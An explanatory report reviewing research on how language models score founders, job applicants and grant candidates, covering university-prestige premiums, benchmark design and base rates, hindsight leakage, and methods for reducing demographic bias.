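There is good evidence that GPT-4.1 treated founders differently a year later, but not that any particular effect had changed. Facchini can't tell why, because the 2025 records don't include which model answered. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, or replaced it. The yearly change is also harder to interpret because a premium in Claude's results rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model identifier, so a single repeat is not enough to show how much models normally vary between runs.

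The name-level test shows whether the premium would hold for other founder names, and another set of 36 names would probably give a similar result. But the audit used only three elite universities and three ordinary ones, so nobody knows whether the premium would hold between others, such as Princeton and the University of Oregon.

Newer models are also hard to compare with the ones they replaced using d values alone. Mistral's premium fell from €24,084 to €19,691, even though its d value rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The d value rose because the newer model's investments varied much less in size, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000.

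DeepSeek's premium for elite universities grew in funding rates but shrank in investment size. In 2025, V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only investment size would have reported that the gap had shrunk by two-thirds. The DeepSeek, Google and Mistral comparisons each span a year, and only the OpenAI pair was available on the same day.

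Providers can retire an audited model at short notice. Google and Mistral have shut down their models from the 2025 audit, the service Facchini used no longer offers DeepSeek V3.1, and OpenAI will shut down the fourth model, GPT-4.1, on January 14, 2027. Stated notice periods for established models range from none at Google to six months at OpenAI and Mistral, but the latter two gave only three months in these cases. On October 8, 2026, Google started sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog. An investor who had audited the older model in September could have been using a different one by mid-October without changing any code.

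This is a problem for rules that let a company rely on one bias audit for up to a year, such as New York City's rule for hiring tools. A VC firm could still have used the 2025 results in 2026 to tell that founders from elite universities got more. But the amounts were out of date, and for DeepSeek, so was the stage of the decision at which the bias appeared. To keep its figures current, a firm has to repeat the test when the provider announces a change, and occasionally even when it doesn't.

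### Is it the university or the country?

MIT and the University of Guayaquil differ in both reputation and country. To separate the two effects, *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) also tested a prestigious university in a developing country, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), and a little-known American one, Framingham State. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, including hiring, scholarships, research grants and business loans. Only the candidates' names and universities varied. The table shows the average scores.

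| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM: 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil: 7.45 |

On average, the prestigious universities scored 0.185 points higher than the others, and the American universities scored 0.126 points higher than the Latin American ones. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that models respond mainly to prestige. But the margins of error overlap, and in the hiring scenarios the country gap (0.187 points) was larger than the prestige gap (0.160).

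A simpler possible explanation is a bonus for MIT alone, which would produce both effects because MIT counts as both prestigious and American. The average scores for UNAM, Framingham State and Guayaquil are within 0.08 points of one another, and MIT's is 0.23 points above the best of them. An earlier experiment in the same paper fits this explanation, with MIT scoring 0.19 points above the University of Chile, which scored about the same as the National University of Colombia. The models may be rewarding a few world-famous names rather than prestige in general, but testing that would take many more universities.

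Effects of this size matter mainly near a cut-off. They are somewhat larger than they look because the models' scores varied little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 to 0.9 points for the profiles from MIT and Guayaquil. The differences between Anglo, Latino and Arabic names were smaller and not statistically significant, although each group had only one name.

A profile's stated location can matter too. In January 2024, Nakano, Shimari and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick software teams from real GitHub profiles (*Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?*, 2024). Each prompt gave the usernames, short biographies and locations of eight people, two each from the United States, India, Nigeria and Poland, and GPT-4 had to choose six. It chose both Americans in 37% of teams, both Indians in 50%, both Nigerians in 63% and both Poles in 64%.

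An American location helped candidates, despite the apparent bias against Americans. When Nakano and colleagues labelled the Nigerian profiles as American, the share of teams with both rose from 63% to 74%. The same label raised the share from 50% to 56% for the Indian profiles and from 64% to 70% for the Polish ones. Something in the Americans' own usernames or biographies must therefore have hurt them more than their location helped. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the model penalised American locations. The model is now very old, and biographies of fewer than 20 words gave it little to go on besides location.

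Newer models sometimes favour people from poorer countries. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, a list of mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, tended to choose the person from the Global North. The large models' preference depended mostly on national income, and was weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. When requests came one at a time, every model approved all of them.

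This test is about who should get help, so it shows little about how the models rate ability. A model could give a scarce dataset to a researcher in Malawi because she needs it more and still rate her below an American colleague for a job. Together, these studies are weak evidence that models generally penalise poorer countries. They better support the conclusion that the direction of any bias depends on the model and the decision.

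### Is a famous university evidence of ability?

A candidate's university, unlike their name, can be relevant to an employer. Elite universities select students partly on academic ability and may teach them well, so their graduates could be better candidates on average. For this reason, Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair. But admission also depends partly on family income and country of birth, so two equally able people can have very different chances of attending Harvard.

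How much weight the university deserves depends on what else the evaluator knows. In a standard statistical model, the best estimate of someone's ability combines the evidence of their own work with the average for people from their university:

estimate = w × (work evidence) + (1 − w) × (university average)

w = A² / (A² + E²)

Here, A is the spread of ability among graduates of the same university and E is the typical error in the work evidence. Suppose graduates of two universities differ by 10 points on average, and A is also 10. With no evidence of work, the fair estimates for one graduate of each university differ by the full 10 points. If both then do equally well on a task where E is 10, the gap should shrink to 5. If they do equally well on a more accurate task, where E is 5, it should shrink to 2. If the premium is a rational use of information, it should therefore fade as the model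 sees more of a person's work.

The argument also requires the model to have the averages right. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano invent 8,000 academic CVs for people at two famous and two little-known American universities. The model gave permanent posts far more often to people at the famous universities, although in reality such posts are more common at less research-intensive institutions. A model that gets such averages wrong can give a university too much weight, even if some weight would be reasonable.

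It is less clear why the premium persists when gaps by race and gender have mostly become small. Facchini suggests that models learned the premium from text about past investments, in which investors typically rewarded elite degrees. Howell and colleagues add the plausible but untested explanation that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but have not targeted institutional status.

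### What happens when the model can see the work?

Peer review, in which researchers judge a scientific paper before publication, is a useful test because the reviewer sees the work itself. Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini ten papers from a leading journal under invented author names. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State, also in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so country cannot explain any difference in scores within a pair.

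The model gave authors at the little-known universities quality scores about 1% lower when it acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in all three scientific fields and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Recommendations to reject also rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. All ten papers had already been published, so few were close to rejection, and prestige might change more decisions on borderline work.

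In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They gave each paper a single author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group, but they usually gave a paper the same rating whichever university was listed. Among papers that the conference had rejected, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the highly ranked university higher in 27% of comparisons and the other version higher in 8%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 4% and 1%.

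Tied ratings can hide a slight preference. A model calculates a probability for every possible rating before it gives one, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average that is more precise than a whole-number rating. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B's whole-number ratings tied 94% of the time. On the more precise average, the highly ranked university won 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one won 27%. But even a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win, so these percentages show how consistent the preference is, not how large. The preference would matter most if an employer used such averages to rank people with equal ratings.

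The models' written reviews sometimes mentioned the university. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", while another review called one with Carnegie Mellon a good sign. A shortage of equipment might matter for a research proposal, but it is a poor reason to mark down a finished paper. The lower-ranked group included universities in Nigeria and Ethiopia, so part of the gap may reflect the universities' countries rather than their rank.

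Assigning universities at random proves that the name changed the score, but a test with invented authors can't show whether the name would have been a useful clue for real papers. Howell and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that any penalty here must be bias because the papers were identical and the university added no information. A reviewer can't check from the text whether the authors ran every experiment properly, and might reasonably rely on what is usual at their university.

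Strong evidence of work seems to shrink the elite-university premium. In their last experiment, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache varied both the candidate's university and the journal they had published in. With a paper in a marginal journal, the candidate from MIT scored 6.23 and the one from Guayaquil 5.69. With a paper in *Nature*, the scores were 7.97 and 7.82, so the gap fell from about 0.53 points to 0.15. The journal affected the score 5.7 times as much as the university did.

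This result needs some caution. The models rarely gave very high scores, so the MIT candidate may have had little room to rise. The choice of journals was also extreme, and Leyva-Vázquez edits the marginal one, although the result does not favour it. A journal's name is also a sign of prestige, and researchers at poorer universities may struggle to publish in *Nature* for reasons other than the quality of their work, such as language and cost.

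The same pattern appears in hiring tests that give models a full work history. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso and colleagues replaced the universities on real résumés with Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known ones. Twelve models released up to 2024 then scored how well each résumé matched a job, across 40 occupations. The type of university affected scores in more occupations than race or gender did. The share of occupations affected rose from 20% with Llama 3 to 40% with Llama 3.1.

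The effects were tiny in the better models. Llama 3.1 scored graduates of women's colleges at most 0.03 points lower than Ivy League graduates on a ten-point scale, averaged over groups of occupations. It scored graduates of historically Black colleges the same as Ivy League graduates or up to 0.03 points higher. GPT-4o showed almost no difference. These averages aren't evidence of a large advantage for elite universities, although opposite effects in different jobs could cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women's colleges a small penalty in every group of occupations, which may have had more to do with gender than with prestige.

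Two studies of Gemini 2.0 Flash allow a rough comparison. In Facchini's audit, which gave the model only a university to go on, its premium for elite universities was 0.42 standard deviations. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave it full freelancer profiles, having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered the score by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The studies differ both in what they varied (the university or the level of the degree) and in the decision (investing or hiring a programmer). Still, the results fit the idea that education counts for much less once a model has information about what someone has done.

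For an investor or employer, the risk is therefore greatest when profiles contain little information. A system that is given only a name, a university and a job title will probably give the university a lot of weight. This will most affect people with little work history, including new graduates and first-time founders.

### What data would settle the dispute?

None of these experiments can show whether the premium is justified, because invented candidates have no real outcomes. Testing this would require outcomes that investors' own preferences can't influence, which excludes the large funding rounds that Ozince and Ihlamur counted as success.

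A better study would follow a group of applicants and record their university, family income, country of birth, the quality of a work sample judged by people who can't see the university, and later performance on a measure that doesn't depend on reputation. Researchers could then compare people whose work samples were equally good. If those from elite universities performed no better later, there would be no case for scoring them higher when their work is visible.

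If graduates of elite universities did perform better, the next step would be to compare people with similar family incomes and countries of birth. If the difference then disappeared, that would suggest the degree had been a proxy for background. The degree could still help predict who succeeds, since a founder with wealthy parents can afford to go longer without a salary, but rewarding it would mean rewarding the parents' money. If the difference remained, it would be better evidence that the university selects for ability or teaches it.

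The study would also have to include people whom the model would have rejected. Employers normally learn how someone performs only after hiring them, so they don't find out which rejected applicants would have done well. An employer could find out by interviewing or hiring a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. Such data are scarce. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers lack a large set of résumés whose true ranking is known and that weren't in the models' training data.

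A cheaper experiment could test now whether models use the university as evidence of ability. Researchers could swap the university on the same profiles while adding evidence in stages, starting with the university alone, then a work history, then a sample of code that experts have already graded. If a model does use the university this way, the premium it gives elite universities should shrink at roughly the rate the formula predicts. If the premium stayed the same after the code was added, it would be much harder to defend.

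## Are founders and grant applicants scored fairly when money is at stake?

When researchers change only the founder's name on a start-up pitch, language models show little bias against women or minority founders, much as in hiring. The larger risk in funding comes from the records developers use to train and test the models. These records mostly cover people earlier investors backed, so a model can look accurate just by matching those investors' choices. Evidence on grants and scholarships is scarce.

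### Who is missing from the records

An employer usually knows within a year or two whether a new hire can do the job, but an investor waits much longer. Chen and colleagues, who built VCBench, say that companies that reach a stock-market listing, major sale or very large funding round usually do so 8 to 12 years after they are founded. A VC firm that starts using a model today will probably replace it several times before learning how the original model's picks turned out.

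Early results can also mislead. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes 243 investments by Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager that backs young companies. Sapphire had written off none of the 73 investments it made in the last two years, but 43 of the 142 that were at least three years old. Across the whole portfolio, a score based only on the year of investment would have ranked a surviving company above a write-off 72% of the time. A model that happened to give higher scores to recent investments would therefore have seemed good at predicting which companies survive.

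Rejected founders are a harder problem, because nobody sees how they would have done with the money. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women start companies. In each group, 10% would succeed with funding and none would succeed without it. Investors fund 200 of the men and 50 of the women at random, so 20 men and 5 women succeed. If a dataset counts everyone else as a failure, the success rate is 2% for men and 0.5% for women. A model trained on that dataset will predict that men are four times as likely to succeed.

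Leaving out unfunded founders removes this particular bias, since both rates are then 10%. But real investors don't choose at random. If they back women only when their records are unusually strong, funded women will do better than funded men, and a model may learn to favour women. If they never back people without a degree, the data contain nothing about how such founders perform.

VCBench leaves out unfunded founders. It covers about a fifth of the American start-ups that raised more than $100,000 in the years it samples, which its researchers estimate at roughly 45,000. Sapphire's portfolio also leaves out unfunded founders, so Tang and colleagues can't say how many good companies their system would have rejected.

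Investors' past choices can also affect scores when success is defined as getting investment. In *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025), a model has to predict whether a start-up will raise a Series A, usually its first large round from VC firms, within 12 months. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) had language models assess 600 pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*. Statistical models then used those assessments to predict with 85% accuracy whether the founder got a deal. This is a reasonable way to study investors but a risky way to choose founders, because if the investors on the show undervalued some founders, a model that did the same would get a higher accuracy score.

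The outcome a model is trained to predict could matter a great deal for women. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (2020) cites research by Guzman and Kacperczyk, using records that start in 1995, in which ventures led by women were 63% less likely to get outside funding but equally likely to reach a stock-market listing or a sale. The funding gap doesn't prove discrimination, because men and women may have started different kinds of companies. Even so, a model trained to predict funding would probably give women lower scores, while one trained to predict listings and sales might not.

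### What VCBench found

VCBench contains 9,000 anonymised founder profiles, 810 of them (9%) from successful founders. Founders count as successful if their company reached $500 million through a sale, a listing or funding, the same threshold as in Ozince and Ihlamur's study. The unsuccessful founders' companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start, then had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. Companies with middling outcomes, such as a $50 million sale, fit neither definition, so the two groups are probably easier to tell apart than the founders an investor meets.

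In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave the profiles to nine models that had no special training for the task. In the table, the number of founders picked is an estimate based on the next two columns. The last column combines those two, giving more weight to the share of picks that succeeded, because a bad investment costs a VC firm more than a missed one.

| Model | Founders picked, out of 9,000 | Picks that succeeded | Successes found | Combined score (F0.5) |
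|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,400 | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2,800 | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 2,300 | 16.9% | 48.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | about 450 | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 280 | 29.5% | 10.1% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 180 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% |
| o3 | about 130 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | about 60 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
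| DeepSeek-V3 | about 40 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |

The models differed most in the share of founders they picked. DeepSeek-V3 picked fewer than one in 200, while Gemini 2.5 Flash picked nearly half. A founder's chances could therefore depend more on which model a firm uses than on anything in the profile.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with human investors. In reality, about 1.9% of American start-ups at this stage meet the definition of success, compared with 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, and 5.6% of those backed by leading VC firms, which is 2.9 times the average. GPT-4o's 29.1% is 3.2 times VCBench's 9%, so it appears to have slightly outperformed the leading firms.

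These results don't show whether the models are fair. The profiles don't record sex or ethnicity, so nobody can use them to check whether a model misses successful women more often than successful men. Chen and colleagues warn that LinkedIn and Crunchbase are more likely to omit or inconsistently record underrepresented groups, self-funded companies and industries outside technology. Companies founded in 2017 also had less time to succeed than those founded in 2012, so some that were counted as failures may still succeed.

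In a later study, *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), Yagiz Ihlamur trained a conventional statistical model on VCBench's career records. The strongest predictor of success was whether the founder had already sold a company or taken one public. In the training data, 8.5% of founders with no such exit succeeded, compared with 23% of those with one and 60% of those with two. But in the sample Ihlamur used to check the model, 84% of successful founders had no earlier exit, and their careers looked almost the same as those of founders who failed.

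On the half of VCBench that the organisers keep private, the model picked 73 of the 405 founders who succeeded and 151 who failed. Relying on earlier exits may well be good investing, but it doesn't help founders without one, who make up most of those who succeeded.

University prestige was a weaker guide. The founders Ihlamur's model wrongly picked had, on average, attended more prestigious universities than those it correctly picked. Ihlamur also tried a rule that selected previous founders with a science or technology degree from a top-ten university. In the training data, 21.6% of them succeeded, more than twice the overall rate, so a combination that includes prestige does have some predictive value. Ihlamur dropped the rule because it picked too many unsuccessful founders in biotechnology and investment, where elite degrees are common among successful and unsuccessful founders alike.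 Such mistakes matter because current models offer more money to founders from elite universities, as Facchini found.

### When success is rare, most picks are wrong

VCBench's success rate of 9% is nearly five times the real one. Chen and colleagues raised it deliberately, because a test with very few successes gives unstable results, but it makes the models' picks look much more reliable than they would be in practice. If p is the base rate, r the share of successes that a scorer finds and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then:

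share of flagged founders who succeed = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Take a scorer that finds 20% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. The table shows what happens when it screens 10,000 founders.

| | At VCBench's rate (9%) | At the real rate (1.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who will succeed | 900 | 190 |
| Successes flagged | 180 | 38 |
| Failures flagged | 182 | 196 |
| Share of flagged founders who succeed | 50% | 16% |

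The scorer is equally good in both columns, but at the real success rate there are far fewer successes to find and slightly more failures to flag by mistake.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's 29% on VCBench would fall to about 7% at the real rate, still above the leading VC firms' 5.6%. Correcting the inflated base rate alone therefore doesn't reverse the comparison with humans. Chen and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection to that comparison. Investors can choose only among founders they meet and have to compete for the best of them, while the models could pick anyone on the list.

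A low base rate also magnifies unequal treatment. Suppose half of the 10,000 founders went to elite universities, and each half contains the same number of future successes. The scorer correctly flags 20% of the successes in each half, but it also flags 2% of the failures from elite universities and 1% of the other failures. At VCBench's success rate, it flags 181 founders from elite universities and about 136 others, an impact ratio of 0.75. At the real rate, it flags 117 and 68, a ratio of 0.58. The disparity grows because most of the flagged founders are now failures, so the unequal error rates largely determine who is flagged. An audit that used VCBench's mix of founders would understate the disparity.

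### Prediction or hindsight?

A model can appear to predict what happened to a company when the outcome was already in its training data. Chen and colleagues tested for this by giving two models less heavily anonymised profiles, which left out the founder's name but kept employers, universities and dates. With these profiles, o3 found 21% of the successes, up from 7%, and 52% of its picks succeeded, up from 42%. The extra detail may itself have helped, but the researchers suspect that the models did better mostly because they identified the founders.

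Kleinert and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested models on 171 real start-up pitches. The models were good at reproducing how much money the ventures had raised. Their predictions of which ventures would survive also looked accurate, but largely because they had already encountered some of the ventures' digital footprints. Extra information, including social cues, could improve the models' evaluations but also lead to anchoring (sticking too closely to a figure they had seen) and herding (following other people's choices). Herding is a particular concern for VC firms that include other investors' behaviour in their scores, because a founder whom other investors had overlooked would be penalised again.

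Web searches can introduce hindsight even when the model has no memory of a company. DealsFlow, which Sapphire uses, uses GPT-6 Luna to read a founder's pitch deck together with web pages and entries from the British company register. The model rates six categories, including the founders, the market and sales so far. Ordinary code then combines the ratings and caps those in four factual categories unless an outside source supports them. A second call to the model can lower a rating but not raise it.

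On the 142 older investments, the final score had a correlation of 0.45 with the return, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Tang and colleagues warn that this may overstate the system's skill, because the searches returned web pages from 2026 rather than from the date of the investment. The register also showed whether a company had since closed, and GPT-6 Luna's knowledge ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes.

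Their main check compared how often outside sources supported the factual categories, which was 64% of the time for investments that more than doubled in value and 38% for write-offs. Successful companies may already have had more customers and press coverage when they applied, or may have attracted the coverage later, and the data can't separate the two. A score based only on the amount of outside support had a correlation of 0.22 with returns, so such support doesn't explain everything. But the model based its other judgements on the same undated pages, so they could be contaminated too.

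The rule about outside sources also creates a fairness problem. If no source supports any of a company's factual claims, its highest possible score is 85.3 out of 100 at an early stage and 73.3 at a later one. With a cut-off of 75, the later-stage company would fail however good it was. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that having few public traces may be associated with a founder's location, background or lack of connections. The search can also miss existing evidence. In a separate check of 20 new applications, reviewers found support for 7 of the 32 categories that the system had labelled unsupported.

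The cap lowered scores on the older investments by only 1.2 points on average. Sapphire also sends companies with little public evidence to a human analyst. But DealsFlow can automatically reject applications that score below a cut-off the fund sets, and its developers did not test whether it disadvantages any group of founders.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided hindsight by testing predictions about 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All had launched after the models' training data ended. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, and the researchers turned the results into rankings. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised. For the human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three trained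 investors, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.45.

This is good evidence that models can forecast without knowing the answer, though 30 projects is a small sample. They forecast how much the public would pledge, not whether the company would later do well. If backers give less to some founders because of who they are, a perfect forecast would reflect that prejudice. Csaszar and colleagues make a similar point about their own earlier finding that language models' ratings of pitches correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' ratings. Without data on real outcomes, such agreement may only mean that the models and the investors have the same biases.

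### Changing the founder's name, or the founder's style

Paired-profile tests can be run even when outcomes are missing. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and Wang (2026) collected 26,000 evaluations in which GPT judged identical start-up pitches under names that suggested different genders and races. GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented groups. It ranked them last less often, but it didn't rank them first more often.

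Whether coming last less often helps a founder depends on how many founders a firm takes. If four founders have identical pitches, each should come first 25% of the time and last 25% of the time. Suppose a Black founder still comes first 25% of the time but comes last only 15% of the time. He gains if the firm interviews the top three founders, but not if it meets only the winner. VC firms reject nearly everyone, so most are closer to meeting only the winner.

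Botelho and Wang call this pattern "symbolic compliance", meaning that the model avoids overt discrimination without changing how it judges. To test this, they had GPT evaluate pitches alongside simulated opinions from a biased human. GPT corrected the opinion more readily when the simulated human objected openly to the founder's identity than when the same bias was phrased as a neutral business criticism, but even then its corrections were limited.

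GPT wasn't obviously wrong to treat the two differently. A business criticism may be sound, and even when prejudice lies behind it, the wording may not show it. A careful human colleague could easily miss it too. But the result means a firm can't rely on a model to filter out its staff's prejudices. If partners' notes or call transcripts go into the system, a low opinion of a founder may become part of an apparently neutral score.

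AI systems can also be biased by how a founder writes. CUHK Business School's *Does AI perpetuate the boy's club in startups?* describes experiments that Li Hongfei of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and three colleagues ran on ChatGPT. ChatGPT chose "assertive", "expressive" and "warm" to describe successful entrepreneurs, both men and women. It also gave higher marks to real business ideas from Reddit when they were written in a warmer, more collaborative style, which the researchers classed as feminine.

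The preference reversed in favour of assertive, risk-taking pitches when ChatGPT had to act as an investor and weigh personality traits and business details to reach an investment decision. Li's explanation is that a model told to calculate a score with a formula processes the task as mathematics and doesn't detect that gender is involved. That may be right, but the researchers changed the role, the formula and the information about the founder together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

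Favoring assertive pitches also differs from favoring men, because a woman who writes assertively would benefit. It would lead to disparate impact only if women's pitches are less assertive on average. This distinction probably explains why the Hong Kong result is compatible with Facchini's finding that models gave women more money. Facchini used the same pitches for men and women, so the test could not detect a penalty for style.

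Human investors don't seem to penalise women's names on a cold pitch either. In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2025) sent 80,000 emails about promising but fictitious start-ups to 28,000 venture capitalists and angels (wealthy people who invest their own money), assigning the sender's gender and race at random. Women received 9% more interested replies than men pitching the same projects, and Asian founders received 6% more than White founders. The study used only Asian and White names, so it provides no comparable baseline for Black or Hispanic founders. The results were first released in 2019, and investors' behaviour may have changed since.

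In 2017, start-ups with male founders received $35 for every dollar that went to start-ups with female founders, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This gap is compatible with the earlier finding, because total funding also depends on how many women start companies, who can introduce them to investors, and what happens in meetings. Gornall and Strebulaev suggest that research on investors' biases should focus on networks and in-person contact.

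Auditing a founder score by swapping names on written pitches therefore tests a stage where human investors showed no bias against women. A model that passes has matched the humans at that stage, but it could still reproduce any bias in their later choices, through its training data or through scores that reward well-known backers.

### Grants, scholarships and charity

Far less is known about how models score grant applicants, partly because so few funders allow AI to play a part in their decisions. The closest evidence for research grants comes from peer review, where Howell and colleagues, among others, found a consistent preference for authors at highly ranked universities. Grant reviewers judge work that hasn't been done yet, so they have less evidence to weigh against a university's name. The preference could therefore be stronger for proposals than for finished papers, but this is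 an untested guess.

The closest evidence on charitable aid is Lukk's FairFund-Bench, where the reason for someone's need affected the models' decisions roughly ten times as much as race or gender did. The models favoured people whose hardship had an outside cause over people who seemed to have caused it themselves, as the public tends to. A hardship fund might not want this preference. If its rules count only current need, two students with the same debts should get the same score even if one was laid off and the other quit.

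Neither kind of study shows how a real grant programme would treat real applicants. Scholarship funders can find out more easily than investors, because many rejected students go to university anyway and leave a record of how they did. A funder could compare how applicants from different groups who were rejected just below the cut-off later performed. If the women consistently got better degrees than men with the same scores, the model probably underrated the women.

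## What reduces the bias, and what only appears to?

Removing signs of a person's race or sex before the model reads the profile is more reliable than asking the model to ignore them, though it leaves proxies in place. Editing how the model represents race and gender internally has also worked well in tests, but a company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't do that. Human reviewers often follow biased recommendations, although recruiters at a Danish job site partly corrected them.

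### Removing names and other fields

Removing applicants' names stops a model from basing its decision on those names. When Rozado replaced them with neutral labels, the preference for women disappeared. But other details can still reveal someone's group and change the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés for information technology jobs, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni tech network. Open-weight models recommended more interviews when the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, than when it was Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White.

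Identifying details have to be removed before any model summarises the profile, because the name can affect the wording of the summary. It is also safer to have ordinary software or a person remove them than to use a model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, let two models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves, leaving out any information they were meant to ignore. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 still left gendered pronouns in 33% of these messages, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, left them in 78%.

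An employer that deletes demographic data altogether will find it harder to check for bias later. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their age and gender in 2021. To audit its recommendations, Kaya and Bogers (2026) had to infer the missing genders from first names in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. This worked for about 95% of people, but names are a much poorer guide to age or disability. It is better to keep such data where only the auditor can see it.

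### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested several versions in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. Some asked the model not to discriminate, repeating the word "really" up to four times, others warned of legal consequences, and one asked the model to decide as it would if the profile were anonymised. These instructions worked well in short, simple scenarios.

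Christian and Mazor tested whether a model told to disregard a person's race and gender behaves as if it didn't know them. They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, plus a blind version that mentioned neither race nor gender.

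The table shows the average size of the gap between the models' answers and their answers to the blind version, regardless of direction. The gap is measured in logits, which express a change in the odds of a yes. A shift of 1.34 logits can raise a 50% chance of a yes to 79%, and one of 3.85 can raise it to 98%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
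| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without race and gender, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without demographic information. The first three instructions still partly reduced the average gaps between groups, and the last left no detectable gap by race or gender. An auditor checking only group averages would have recorded an improvement, even though the models were making quite different decisions about individuals. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men, but it favoured women when told to decide as if it didn't know the applicants' demographics.

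Christian and Mazor got much better results by giving each model the answer from a copy of itself that had received only the blind version. Both models usually adopted that answer, and the gaps between groups were no longer statistically significant. For profile scoring, it is simpler to send the model only the redacted profile.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether fairness instructions still work in a more realistic hiring prompt. They took 120 real IT résumés, discarded nine very long ones, and added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity.

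In the simple version of the test, the racial gap was below two percentage points in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, copied from Meta's careers page. With Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. With GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points.

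Asking these three commercial models to explain briefly before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants and women. The diversity statements on Meta's page don't explain this, because the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted them.

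Every prompt contained a fairness instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the gaps would have been larger or smaller without one. But it shows that an instruction can pass a simple test and then fail when a recruiter adds a paragraph about the company.

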